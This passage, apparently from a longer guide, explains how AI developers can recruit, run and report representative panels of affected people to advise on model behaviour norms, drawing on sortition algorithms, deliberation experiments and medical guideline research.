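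Some people volunteer more readily than others, so the pool of volunteers doesn't match the affected group. Quotas correct the panel's balance on the traits they cover, but they give volunteers unequal chances of being chosen. Suppose 80 of 100 volunteers are graduates and the developer reserves five of ten seats for graduates. Each graduate then has about a 6% chance of a seat (5/80), while everyone else has a 25% chance (5/20).

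When quotas cover several traits, the developer also has to decide how to divide the chances of selection among the volunteers. Suppose six people volunteer for two seats. The quotas require that one member has regular access to a clinician and the other doesn't, and that one is under 40 and the other is over 40. Ann, Bea and Carl are over 40 and have access. Dev is under 40 and doesn't have access. Ema is under 40 and has access, and Finn is over 40 and doesn't.

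Only four panels meet both quotas: Dev with Ann, Dev with Bea, Dev with Carl, and Ema with Finn. It is therefore impossible to give everyone the same one in three chance of a seat. Ann, Bea and Carl can serve only with Dev, so if each of them had a one in three chance, Dev would always serve and Ema and Finn never would.

Let *p* be the probability that the lottery picks a panel that includes Dev. If Ann, Bea and Carl share the other seat equally, each has a chance of *p*/3, while Ema and Finn each have a chance of 1 − *p*. LEXIMIN, the algorithm that Flanigan and colleagues developed, makes the lowest chance as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. The lowest chance peaks when *p*/3 = 1 − *p*, which gives *p* = 3/4.

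The table compares LEXIMIN with two alternatives. One fills a single seat at a time, drawing the first member at random and then the second from those who would complete a valid panel. The other is Goldilocks, an algorithm proposed in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) and designed to avoid both very high and very low chances of selection.

| Chance of a seat | One seat at a time | LEXIMIN | Goldilocks |
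|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Bea and Carl (each) | 22% | 25% | 19% |
| Dev | 67% | 75% | 58% |
| Ema and Finn (each) | 33% | 25% | 42% |

A real assembly has far too many valid panels to list, so LEXIMIN starts with a few. It finds the fairest lottery over them, then searches for the panel that would improve the lottery most. It adds that panel and repeats these steps until no further panel would help.

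Flanigan and colleagues used data from ten real assemblies to compare LEXIMIN with an older algorithm that filled seats one at a time. In one assembly, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so the average chance of selection was 6.4%. The lowest chance under LEXIMIN was 2.6%, while the older algorithm gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03% or less. The people it nearly excluded tended to have several traits that were too common in the pool, as Ann does in the example.

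LEXIMIN's weakness is that people can gain by lying. If Ann claimed to be under 40 and to have no access to a clinician, her chance of being selected would rise from 25% to 33%. Baharav and Flanigan report that in less balanced pools, a volunteer can guarantee herself a seat this way. This is a concern for developers that define strata by experience, because they often can't check what people write on the form. They can at least avoid announcing which kinds of people they are short of.

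Goldilocks reduces the incentive to lie. Its main version minimises the sum of two ratios, the highest chance divided by the average and the average divided by the lowest. In the example, this sum is 3*p* + 1/*p*, which is smallest when *p* is about 0.58. Dev's chance falls, but so do Ann's, Bea's and Carl's. The trade-off was much milder in real assembly data, where Goldilocks usually came close to the best possible values for both the lowest and the highest chance.

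LEXIMIN also draws from only a small number of the valid panels, so some pairs of volunteers may almost always serve together, or never do. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) propose giving every valid panel the same chance. This is equivalent to drawing random panels until one meets all the quotas. Their faster method of doing this worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. It was less fair to individuals than LEXIMIN, but when they removed the quotas for one trait, such as age, its panels were more likely than LEXIMIN's to meet those quotas by chance. A developer with twelve seats and three or four quotas could probably just have a computer redraw until it found a valid panel.

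These methods distribute the chances of selection only among volunteers. People who can't read the invitation have no chance of a seat, and quotas for age and clinic access may not reveal that they are missing. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) includes simulations in which a seat-by-seat method met its quotas but was unfair to groups without quotas. The developer should compare the pool of volunteers with the list of people it invited, and send reminders or offer to telephone where few have replied.

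In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes giving a representative council power over model behaviour. A lottery would select its 100 members from across the United States, and they would serve for two years after a three-month briefing on AI. They would choose three model constitutions from proposals by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. A developer would have to train its model on one of the three to qualify for federal contracts.

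Frazier presents this as a sketch and concedes that it may have fatal flaws. A two-year term, for example, would probably put off many carers and people with insecure jobs. The council is meant to represent the general public, so it couldn't replace consultation with small affected groups, which a random draw of 100 people would often miss.

### Election by the group

Election, unlike invitation or lottery alone, gives the developer an authorised representative who may be able to consent on the group's behalf. Someone has to decide who may vote, invite candidates, let voters question them, hold the ballot, and provide a way to remove the winner. This takes months. The developer shouldn't run the election itself, since it has an interest in the result, but it can pay an existing body to do so.

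Deciding who may vote can be the hardest step. To vote for Norway's Sámi Parliament, people must declare that they consider themselves Sámi and generally show that they, a parent, a grandparent or a great-grandparent spoke Sámi at home. A Finnish court added people to the electoral roll of Finland's Sámi Parliament against the parliament's wishes, and the United Nations Human Rights Committee later found that this violated Sámi rights.

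Elections favour candidates who are already well known, and some voting rules shut out minorities. If each voter has five votes for five seats, an organised 60% of voters can win all five. Under the single transferable vote, in which voters rank the candidates, any subgroup with more than a sixth of the votes can secure a seat if its members rank their own candidates first. People with both diabetes and an eating disorder would probably still be too few, so they would need a reserved seat. Low turnout, uncontested seats and winners who all come from one branch suggest that the result reflects only part of the group.

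### People who speak for someone else

Teams sometimes use people who resemble or work with the affected group instead of recruiting its members. Delgado and colleagues describe a project in which educators played the part of children, and another in which actors trained to play patients tried out a health counselling bot. An interviewee in industry suggested asking colleagues with backgrounds similar to the target group's, but admitted that technology company employees might be "strange in different ways".

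In other projects, user research specialists spoke to participants and told the engineers what they had learned. The specialists could explain the technology to participants, but they could also emphasise some participants' views and omit others. One technical researcher said of the participants, "I hardly got to talk to them at all". A developer can reduce the risk of selective reporting by having the people who write its norms attend some sessions.

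Sometimes a proxy is unavoidable. A seven-year-old can't join a panel on her own, and a man with advanced dementia may be unable to follow a discussion. Before choosing a proxy, the developer should check whether the person could take part in some other way. Some autistic people who don't speak can type or use a picture board, and a child can show which of two replies she prefers while a parent sits beside her.

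If none of this works, the developer should ask proxies what they have observed before asking what they think. A 2001 review by Christine Eiser and Rachel Morse found that parents and children agreed fairly well about the child's physical health but poorly about the child's emotional and social life. A father's report that his daughter stopped eating after a conversation with a chatbot is therefore better evidence than his statement that she felt patronised.

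Proxies also have interests of their own. The parent of a fifteen-year-old with diabetes may want the model to tell her about every missed injection, while the teenager may want it to keep these private. Asking a parent, a nurse and a teacher can reveal such conflicts, although they may all share an adult's view. The developer should record that a proxy held the seat.

### Simulated members

Some projects train a model on participants' choices and let it vote for them. One team told Delgado and colleagues that participants changed their priorities while they were still training the model. Some first wanted resources nearby and later gave more weight to poverty, so a model of their first answers would have been out of date before the exercise ended.

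As a cheaper substitute for panel members, a developer can instruct a language model to answer as a sixty-year-old blind woman and then ask it about a draft norm. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson tested this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2025). They argued that online text seldom states who wrote it, so models learn what outsiders say about blind people along with what blind people say themselves. Training also rewards likely answers, which favours a group's most common views.

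Wang and her co-authors compared simulated answers from four models with answers from 3,200 people, covering 16 demographic identities. For some groups, the simulated answers were closer to outsiders' impressions of the group than to its members' own answers. The simulated answers also varied less than the real ones. This is a serious defect in a panel meant to capture differences, because twelve simulated people may all give roughly the same opinion. Wang and her co-authors were more open to using simulations to supplement human participants than to replace them, for example in pilot studies.

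Newer methods give the model much more information about each person. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues simulated 1,052 Americans using two-hour interviews with each of them. The simulations predicted people's answers to a social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But the researchers had to recruit and interview everyone first, so the method doesn't save a developer the work of finding people.

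Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues obtained weaker results in 2025. They ran 19 studies with real people and with simulations built from detailed data about the same people. The simulations matched people's answers with about 75% accuracy, but so did simulations based only on demographics. Because a simulation can score well on this measure by giving typical answers, the researchers also tested whether the simulations reproduced the differences between people. The correlation was only about 0.2, though the detailed data improved it. The simulations were also more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics, whom developers seldom struggle to recruit.

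Stronger models released since these tests may do better. A developer could still use simulations to find confusing questions before a panel meets, but simulations shouldn't replace panel members.

### What members need in order to take part

A well-chosen panel loses its balance if some members can't afford to attend. Google agreed a rate of pay with its roundtable's members and reviewed it as market rates changed. Pay should cover reading and preparation as well as meetings, and the developer should reimburse travel and childcare at once, because some members can't wait a month. The developer should also discuss payment with members in advance. In the United States, earnings above a small monthly allowance reduce Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for disabled and older people with little money, so a fee could leave a member with much less than the developer intended.

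Members need different things to take part. A blind member needs documents that work with a screen reader, a Deaf member may need an interpreter, and people who take insulin need breaks to check their blood sugar and eat. Someone who works nights may prefer to comment in writing. The developer should ask everyone what they need when it invites them, since people who have to raise the matter themselves may decline the invitation.

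A member who speaks little English needs the draft norm in her own language before the meeting, along with examples of the model's replies in that language. If several members share a language, they could first discuss the norm together without an interpreter.

Taking part can also expose people. Publishing the names of members of an eating disorder panel would reveal their diagnoses, and an undocumented migrant could be deported. The developer should let members use pseudonyms, limit which staff can see their real names, and ask before quoting them. Removing names isn't always enough. Flanigan and colleagues kept their assembly data private because it might have identified particular panels or participants. In a language community of 300, a speaker's age and village could identify her.

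Developers should also limit how much they ask of people in small groups. Before recruiting anyone, a developer should read what the group has already published and ask the group's organisations what they have told other companies. With panel members' permission, it can reuse their answers for related norms or share them with other developers. Fixed terms spread the work among more people, and someone who declines an invitation shouldn't receive another every time the company revises a norm.

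## Running the panel and reporting disagreement

Even when a panel has the right members, what some of them know can go unheard or unreported. If only one woman on the insulin panel has an eating disorder, she might say little because the other members keep returning to the price of insulin. Or she might speak up, but the developer's summary might leave out her objection. The developer can address both problems.

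### How a lone member fares

*Some Effects of Proportions on Group Life*, by the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter (1977), is the best-known account of people who are heavily outnumbered in a group. Kanter studied 20 saleswomen in a 300-person sales force at a multinational corporation. She called them tokens because there were so few of them, whether or not the company had hired them for show.

Kanter found that colleagues noticed everything the women did, so their mistakes became common knowledge. The men exaggerated their differences from the women, for instance by telling more sexual jokes and war stories when a woman was present. They also fitted each woman to a familiar type, such as the mother or the pet, and treated her accordingly. On the insulin panel, other members might similarly hear everything the woman says as a remark about eating disorders, even when she is talking about how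 the model words its warnings.

Kanter attributed these effects to rarity itself and expected them to weaken as a minority grew from about 15% of a group to 35% and beyond. Lynn Zimmer disputed this in a 1988 article, *Tokenism and Women in the Workplace*, arguing that numbers alone don't account for women's difficulties at work. In 1992, Christine Williams reported that men in nursing and other mostly female professions often benefited from being rare, which supports Zimmer's argument.

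Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, tested whether the effect of the number of women in a group depends on how the group makes its decision. They randomly assigned 470 people to 94 groups of five, containing zero to five women. Each group decided how to redistribute money its members would later earn by correcting spelling mistakes. About half the groups decided by majority and the rest had to be unanimous; all voted by secret ballot. The researchers recorded each person on a separate audio track. The table shows average shares of the talking in the mixed groups, where an equal share would be 20%.

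| Women in the group | Majority rule: each man | Majority rule: each woman | Unanimity: each man | Unanimity: each woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% | 13.0% | 20.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 25.5% | 16.3% | 24.0% | 17.3% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

Under majority rule, a woman alone with four men spoke roughly 40% less than each of them. When the group had to be unanimous, the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Karpowitz and his co-authors think this is because every vote matters under unanimity, so groups try harder to hear the minority. But unanimity also helped men in the minority, who needed it less. A man alone with four women did 29% of the talking under unanimity and 18% under majority rule.

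After the discussion, each person privately named the most influential member. In groups where women were the minority, a woman came first or tied for first 25% of the time under unanimity and 13% under majority rule. If gender had made no difference, both figures would have been a little under 30%, ignoring ties. There were only 16 groups of each kind, though, so the difference is between four groups and two. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant suggest in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation* that interruptions may be part of the reason. Under majority rule, women in small minorities faced more hostile interruptions than supportive ones, and they lost influence in their own eyes and in other people's.

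These results may not carry over to every panel. All the participants were white and non-Hispanic, nobody moderated the discussions, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the expected direction. Contrary to their prediction, women in groups of three women and two men also talked much less than the men under majority rule. *Democracy and Influence in Small Groups*, an essay the researchers wrote for the Social Science Research Council, acknowledges that other social inequalities still need study. The table therefore can't be used to predict how a disabled person will fare among people who aren't disabled.

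The experiments give little support to the idea that a minority gets a proper hearing once it reaches a fixed share of a group. Women who made up 40% of a group still talked a quarter less than the men under majority rule, while those who made up 20% came close to equality under unanimity. Many organisations nonetheless assume that there is such a "critical mass", and the United Nations and the European Union have recommended a minimum of 30% for women in political bodies.

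Hewstone, Contarello, Voci and colleagues (2006) tested Kanter's theory on women and men in universities, and in their first study the proportion of women had only one effect. Theorists also disagree about whether a larger minority is better off. In *The effects of group proportions on group dynamics*, Tolbert, Andrews and Simons point out that relations should improve as a minority grows if contact reduces prejudice, but worsen if the majority starts to see the minority as competition.

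A developer should therefore ask its panel to look for wording that everyone can accept, instead of settling the norm by majority vote. It should also tell the panel that it is free to end without agreement, because a demand for unanimity can push the last objector into giving way. The developer should watch for a lone professional, such as a doctor on a panel with four patients, who might benefit from unanimity as the lone men did, especially if the patients already defer to him.

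### Reviewing a draft with Diverse Voices

The University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab developed the Diverse Voices method in 2015 to collect comments on draft technology policy from groups that the policy's writers might overlook. *Diverse Voices*, by Magassa, Young and Friedman, is a guide to using it. A behaviour norm is a similar document, and the method is cheap enough for most developers to copy.

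Two facilitators start with a nearly finished draft that its writers are willing to change. They list the groups that the technology could affect, including people who will never use it. They choose at least three groups, favouring those that could suffer the most harm and are least likely to have a say elsewhere. Each group has its own panel of three to six people. At least one must have first-hand experience of the group's situation, and the others can be relatives or people who work for organisations that serve the group.

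Members receive the draft at least two weeks before a 90-minute meeting. The facilitators may make it look rough, since people criticise unfinished work more freely. They open the meeting with short videos and cartoons about the technology so that people who know nothing about it can join in. They then ask for first impressions and spend the next hour going through the draft section by section, asking questions such as what mistakes the wording could lead a policymaker to make.

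Afterwards, the facilitators sort the comments by theme and send the authors a memo. It summarises each point, with supporting quotations and the page numbers of the relevant passages. The authors decide what to change, and the panel members see the revised version before publication. Each panel takes each facilitator about 40 hours, mostly for recruitment and the memo, and each member about six hours.

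The lab first tried the method on a paper about augmented reality, which the draft defined as adding information to a user's normal perception. Members of a disability panel pointed out that the technology could also replace a missing sense, for example by guiding a blind person with sound. This mattered because a rule that switched headsets off in public toilets, to protect privacy, could leave a blind user unable to find the door. The authors changed the definition. The draft also warned that the devices could make bystanders feel watched. The facilitators expected a panel of women to agree, but the women said the devices might make them feel safer in public, and the authors added this to the paper.

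A second trial had less effect. It used law professor Bryant Walker Smith's paper on how governments could promote automated driving. Members of a panel on extreme poverty objected that higher fuel taxes and stricter insurance requirements would punish people who couldn't afford a newer car. One mother said she would drive without registration or insurance because she couldn't take two small children grocery shopping by bus. Smith agreed that his proposals could hurt some very poor people, but he stood by them and left the paper unchanged, and the panel members heard nothing more.

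In *Toward inclusive justice*, the lab later used the method on principles that govern how Washington State's courts adopt technology. The committee responsible for them had asked for help, and it added two principles, one on human contact and one on access in other languages.

The lab judged its method largely by whether the documents changed, and it didn't compare the panels with cheaper ways to find the same faults. One blind reader might well have corrected the definition of augmented reality on her own. The panels were also too small to reveal much disagreement within a group. The panel on imprisonment, for instance, had one man who had been in prison, a prison teacher whose parent had been imprisoned, and a lawyer.

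The panels for the augmented reality paper also missed at least one problem. After the paper came out, the game Pokémon Go became popular, and some young men of colour wrote that they didn't feel safe walking around unfamiliar places while pointing a phone at things. Ryan Calo, the paper's lead author, concluded that the lab should perhaps always include a panel on race.

### Drawing rules for chatbots from separate communities

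In *STELA* (2024), Bergman, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind used separate groups to write rules for language models. They held eight online focus groups between December 2022 and March 2023, two each for women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. All 44 participants lived in the United States.

The researchers first asked experts on each community for examples of offensive language about it. They then used one chatbot to provoke another into replies on these themes, and selected ambiguous conversations. Participants rated six to nine of these for appropriateness on a seven-point scale, discussed them for 90 minutes with a moderator, and rated them again. Two researchers turned the comments into rules. For example, when a participant called a reply "judgmental and mean", the researchers wrote that a chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. Merging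 similar rules left 38, which outside experts checked against the participants' comments.

All four communities wanted accurate information with sources, and none wanted the chatbot to make assumptions about the user. Their other concerns differed. Latino participants objected to the term "illegal aliens", African American participants didn't want a chatbot to infer race from skin colour, and the women put more emphasis on consideration for people's different identities and circumstances.

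Bergman and colleagues also compared the communities' rules with those that developers had written for three earlier models, Claude, Sparrow and Llama 2. About 21% of the communities' rules concerned impartiality, compared with 4% or less of each developer's. Only 11% concerned harmful content, compared with 30% to 73% of the developers' rules.

This last comparison probably exaggerates the difference between communities and developers. The researchers left out the most toxic replies to avoid distressing anyone, so participants had less reason to ask for rules against them. Differences between the communities may also reflect what each one read. One Southeast Asian group discussed a chatbot that wrongly discouraged a student from seeking a scholarship, which may help explain why Southeast Asian participants asked for helpful advice.

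The list also doesn't record how many people wanted each rule. The two researchers kept a rule even if only one of them had drawn it from the discussion, and a single remark could be enough. Each of the 38 rules is therefore best read as evidence that somebody saw a problem. Bergman and colleagues also left open what a developer should do when two communities' rules conflict, and whether rules written this way reduce harm.

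The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* sets out a repeatable process that any group can use to write principles for an AI model. As more groups write their own, developers will face more conflicts between sets of principles.

### Separate panels or one mixed panel

Separate panels protect small subgroups from a majority that talks over them or doesn't understand what they describe. In the experiments by Karpowitz and colleagues, women talked longest in groups without men. Someone who has skipped insulin to lose weight may find it easier to say so among four people who have done the same.

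But people who already agree tend to become more extreme when they discuss an issue together. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together small groups in Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, and in conservative Colorado Springs. After discussing climate change, affirmative action and civil unions, the Boulder groups had become more liberal and most of the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Members' private views also became more alike within each group, which is a problem for a panel meant to capture differences within a subgroup.

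With separate panels, nobody has to answer an objection from another subgroup. People with eating disorders might ask for a complete ban on dose calculations without ever meeting someone who has no clinician and works out his own doses. The developer's staff would then have to choose between two incompatible lists of requests by themselves. In a mixed panel, members can look for a compromise, and each side can check whether it would work.

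Developers can get most of both benefits by holding separate meetings first and a joint one afterwards. Each subgroup writes down its main points and picks two people to present them, so nobody has to face the larger group alone. The extra meeting takes everyone a few more hours. If a developer only wants to know whether a draft would harm one subgroup, a separate panel may be enough.

### Private ballots and open discussion

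People often go along with a group even when they think it is wrong. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants had to say which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors gave the same wrong answer aloud. They agreed with the actors about a third of the time, but far less often when they could write their answers privately.

A private ballot before the discussion shows what members think before they have heard the most confident speaker, and a second ballot afterwards shows who has changed their mind. Bergman and colleagues collected their ratings in this order. But a ballot protects only members' votes, not their share of the discussion. Karpowitz and his co-authors used secret ballots in every group, and the women in most mixed groups still talked less. Reporting votes by subgroup can also break the ballot's secrecy. If only one panel member has an eating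 disorder, a table of votes by subgroup reveals her vote.

Discussion helps prevent votes based on misunderstandings and brings up reasons and options missing from the ballot. Delgado and colleagues cite critics who call a process "pseudo-participation" if people can only evaluate or choose between predefined options. The developer should therefore let members add options before the final vote.

It also helps to ask panel members about a model's replies before asking them about rules. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) warns that when people vote on a precise rule, their answers mix what they want with their predictions of what the rule would do. Someone might vote against "never calculate doses" because she wants help with doses, or because she thinks users would go to a worse website. If she first rates twenty replies, the developer can see which kinds she wants and test which rule produces them.

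### Reporting a split panel

Suppose the developer gives the insulin panel twelve seats, with extra seats for people with eating disorders. After separate meetings and a joint one, the members vote privately on four options. They mark their first choice and any others they could accept. The table shows invented results.

| Option | Regular access to a clinician (4 members) | No regular access (3 members) | Eating disorder (5 members) | Total first choices | Could accept |
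|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never calculate doses | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Calculate unless there are signs that the user is skipping insulin | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Let each user switch calculations on | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Have no specific rule | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Nine of the twelve members could accept allowing calculations with safeguards, but the three who couldn't all have eating disorders, and they are among the people the safeguards are for. "The panel preferred to allow calculations with safeguards" would therefore be a poor summary of this vote. The developer should publish the table, explain how it chose the members, and write "three of the five members with eating disorders" instead of "60%", which would sound like a survey result.

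The report should also give the best reason for each position. In this example, the members who want a ban say that people who skip insulin learn to hide it. Those who favour calculations with safeguards reply that people without a clinician will work out their doses anyway, with worse tools. One man who has managed his own insulin for thirty years wants a setting because he doesn't think he should have to justify himself every time. The member who wants no rule doubts that any wording could cover illness, travel and broken pumps. Members should check this part of the report before publication, since staff can easily soften criticism when summarising it.

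The three members who reject the most widely accepted option should also be able to write a minority statement, which the developer publishes unedited beside its decision. It might read: "A person who wants to misuse insulin won't mention her weight. We were those people, and we would have got the dose." A nondisclosure agreement could prevent this, so the developer should settle the members' right to publish before they join.

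In 2010, a panel of 24 Oregon voters studied a ballot measure on longer prison sentences. Twenty-one opposed it and three supported it. The state's voters' pamphlet printed both numbers along with each side's reasons, so a voter could see that the panel's vote was lopsided and still read the case for the measure.

### Turning the split into a norm

The developer still has to decide what the model will do. Each option on the ballot leads to a different kind of norm, which needs its own justification.

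A single default, such as refusing to calculate doses for anybody, makes sense if a mistake could be fatal, the model can't tell who is at risk, and most users have somewhere safer to turn. Majority support is a weaker justification, because effects on marginalised groups are easy to overlook when the aim is to maximise total benefit, as Bondi, Xu and colleagues argue in *Envisioning Communities* (2021). Refusing everyone would protect people with eating disorders but disadvantage people without a clinician. Both groups are minorities, so a panel that follows the majority could overlook either one.

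A user setting works well when people disagree about values or taste and the person who chooses bears the consequences. It would suit a norm on whether the model uses "autistic person" or "person with autism". It suits insulin calculations badly, because someone who wants to skip doses could switch the calculations on. The developer could require users to set the option up in advance with a clinician, but this would exclude people without one. The developer would also still have to choose a default for everyone who never opens the settings.

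A developer can reasonably have no specific rule when the replies that divide the panel share no feature that a rule could describe, and the model's general principles already produce replies that most members accept. The developer can check the second condition by running the model without the rule on the conversations the panel rated. The developer shouldn't drop the rule just to avoid taking sides, since the model will still have to respond in some way to a request for a dose.

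A rule that depends on context is justified when people disagree because their situations differ and the model can detect the difference. On these results, the developer should try this option first, because the most members accept it and the main objection to it can be tested. Suppose 20 out of every 1,000 requests for a dose come from people who are skipping insulin. If the model flags 80% of those requests and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, it will miss four requests from people skipping insulin, and only 16 of the 114 it flags will come from such people.

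Refusing all 114 people would mostly hurt those who need an ordinary calculation. The model could instead ask a question, or explain the danger of missed doses and say where to get help. The four people it misses are the ones the minority statement describes. Before running the test, the developer should ask the members with eating disorders how many misses would be too many. If the model exceeds that number, it should go back to refusing.

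## Whether varied panels represent a group better

A panel like the one on insulin takes months to recruit and run, so a developer could reasonably ask whether one well-chosen person with diabetes would do as well. The evidence comes mostly from medical committees, juries, and people who rate text for AI research. It somewhat supports varied panels, but less than many of their advocates assume.

### Three meanings of "better"

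Conitzer and colleagues think that consulting a wide range of people about how models should behave would make the system fairer by taking more people's input into account, reduce the chance of missing something important, and win broader acceptance. They offer these benefits as reasons to pursue a research programme, and each would need different evidence to support it.

A panel might represent a group better because its spread of views is closer to the group's. A researcher could test this by putting the same question to the panel and to a large random sample of the group, then comparing the average answers and the amount of disagreement.

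A panel might also notice more harms than a single representative. To test this, a researcher could give the same draft norm to single representatives and to panels, list the problems each found, and check the lists against complaints made after release. The researcher would need to measure how many of the panels' extra problems turn out to be real and serious, because five people's combined list can't be shorter than the longest list any of them wrote alone.

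Finally, members of the group might be more likely to accept a norm if a varied panel had advised on it. A researcher could test this by showing everyone the same norm, telling half of them that one person had advised on it and the other half that a varied panel had, and asking whether they accepted it. Since the norm would be identical, any difference in acceptance would reflect trust in the process.

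A panel can be better in one of these ways and worse in another. Giving five of the insulin panel's twelve seats to people with eating disorders should help it notice harms, but it also makes the panel's mix of views less like the whole group's.

A varied panel also differs from a single representative in both size and variety. To attribute an effect to the variety, a researcher would have to include a panel of the same size whose members are alike, which few studies do.

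### The diversity prediction theorem

In *The Difference* (2007), the social scientist Scott Page popularised a piece of algebra that he called the diversity prediction theorem. Suppose several people estimate a quantity whose true value is *θ*. If *sᵢ* is each person's estimate and *c* is the average of the estimates, then:

(*c* − *θ*)² = average of (*sᵢ* − *θ*)² − average of (*sᵢ* − *c*)²

The squared error of a panel's average estimate equals the average squared error of its members' estimates minus the variance of those estimates. In the example below, two panels of three people estimate what percentage of people who take insulin would accept the draft norm. The true figure is 50%.

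| | Varied panel | Similar panel |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 40, 50, 75 | 60, 62, 64 |
| Average estimate | 55 | 62 |
| Average squared error of the members | (100 + 0 + 625)/3 = 241.7 | (100 + 144 + 196)/3 = 146.7 |
| Variance of the estimates | (225 + 25 + 400)/3 = 216.7 | (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2.7 |
| Squared error of the average | 25 | 144 |

The similar panel's members are closer to the truth on average if the errors are squared, which gives extra weight to the wild guess of 75. Without squaring, the two panels' average errors are almost equal, at 12 and 11.7 points. The similar panel still does much worse as a group, because all three members err in the same direction and their errors don't cancel out when averaged.

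Variance is never negative, so the squared error of a panel's average estimate is never larger than the average squared error of its members. A developer that would otherwise pick one of the three members at random can therefore expect to do at least as well by averaging their estimates. It might have done better by picking the member who said 50, but it had no way of knowing which member to pick.

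Adding variety doesn't always help. If a fourth person joins the varied panel and guesses 95, the variance rises from 217 to 463, but the squared error of the average also rises, from 25 to 225. The newcomer's error is large enough to outweigh the extra variety.

The theorem gives a reason to choose panel members who disagree about the norm. In the sandwich-board experiment, for example, averaging the typical estimates of a student who agreed to wear the board (62%) and one who refused (33%) gives 47.5%, which cancels much of the bias from each student's own choice. Averaging the estimates of two students who both agreed would have left that bias in place, however different they were in age or background.

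All this applies to estimating a group's views because there is a true percentage to estimate, which a behaviour norm lacks. If half the group wants the model to calculate doses and half wants it to refuse, a developer with a perfect estimate of 50% still has to decide which half to side with, because there is no average of "calculate" and "refuse" to adopt. Panel members also tend to give their own opinions instead of estimating everyone else's, so averaging their answers is just a poll of a small sample.

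### Does diversity beat ability?

Lu Hong and Scott Page argued in 2004 that a varied team can solve problems better than a team of the best individuals. They simulated problem solvers searching for the highest number on a large ring of random numbers. Each solver had its own set of three step lengths, and when one got stuck, the next took over from the same place. Teams of randomly chosen solvers did slightly better than teams of the best individual solvers, because the best solvers tended to search in similar ways. Hong and Page also proved that, under certain conditions, the random team almost surely wins if both teams come from a large enough pool.

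The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem is trivial. Its assumptions guarantee that whenever a team is stuck below the best answer, someone in the pool can improve on it, so a large enough random team is bound to succeed. The team of top performers consists of copies of one solver. Thompson concluded that the mathematics does not support claims about real groups of people.

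The theorem also assumes that everybody agrees about which answers are better. Panel members sometimes do agree when they are looking for harms. If a blind member points out that a warning appears only as an image, the others will probably agree that adding text is an improvement. But a man who wants insulin calculations and a woman who wants them banned rank the options differently, so neither can continue from where the other stopped.

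### Medical guideline panels

Medical guidelines are probably the closest well-studied equivalent of behaviour norms. A committee writes rules, and doctors apply them to patients who mostly weren't consulted. Researchers have sometimes given several committees the same task, which shows how much the result depends on who sat on the committee.

For *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse* (1998), Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues convened three nine-member panels on coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart, and three on hysterectomy. They drew the members by stratified random sampling from experts nominated by specialty societies, so that the panels for each procedure would have the same mix. Each panel independently rated the same clinical scenarios from 1 to 9. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which, like alpha, is 1 for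 perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Judgement | Agreement among the three panels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Revascularisation is inappropriate | 94% to 96% | 0.52 |
| Revascularisation is necessary | 92% to 93% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy is inappropriate | 70% to 88% | 0.51 |

A kappa of 0.52 alongside 95% agreement implies that chance alone would have produced about 90% agreement, presumably because the panels judged few of the scenarios inappropriate. The remaining disagreement had large effects when the researchers applied the panels' criteria to patients who had had the operations. The proportion of operations classed as inappropriate varied by 100% between panels, and the proportion classed as necessary varied by 20%. Shekelle and colleagues concluded that such criteria should not by themselves direct the care of individual patients.

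These careful panels of nine were deliberately balanced, but they still disagreed about where to draw the line. A developer's panel on a contested norm is unlikely to be more consistent. Two panels with the same mix can disagree, so if a researcher compares one varied panel with one uniform panel and they disagree, variety may not be the cause.

In *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus*, Hutchings and Raine (2006) gathered evidence on the mix of panel members from 22 studies comparing participants within groups and 30 comparing groups with each other. They found that doctors who perform a procedure tend to rate it as more appropriate than doctors who don't. People whose work is subject to performance criteria were more critical of those criteria than others were. Judgements also differed between countries, but without a clear pattern.

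The review found little general evidence of how members' characteristics, other than specialty, affect a panel's judgements. A person's connection to the rule did matter, which fits the case for defining strata by experience. Hutchings and Raine recommended panels that mix specialties because of their "potential for taking account of a wider range of opinions". That is a sensible reason, but not a finding that mixed panels write better guidelines.

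### Adding patients to the panel

A panel of different specialists still contains only doctors. Armstrong, Mullins and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of patient involvement on clinical practice guideline development*, tested what happens when patients and carers join them. The groups had to choose the questions for a guideline on amyloid scans, which detect a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease. The researchers stratified physicians by role and randomly assigned them to two groups of eight. One group also included a person with mild cognitive impairment, his wife, the wife of a man with dementia and a staff member from the Alzheimer's Association. The other group had four more physicians instead.

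The two groups proposed largely the same questions, benefits and harms. Even the physician-only group thought of misdiagnosis, depression, discrimination, and the loss of a job or insurance. The groups differed mainly in the outcomes they wanted the guideline to examine. The physician-only group asked whether a scan could predict a correct diagnosis of dementia. The group with patients also wanted to know how quickly the disease would progress and whether someone would be impaired after 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 years. The patient explained that he needed this information to plan his life.

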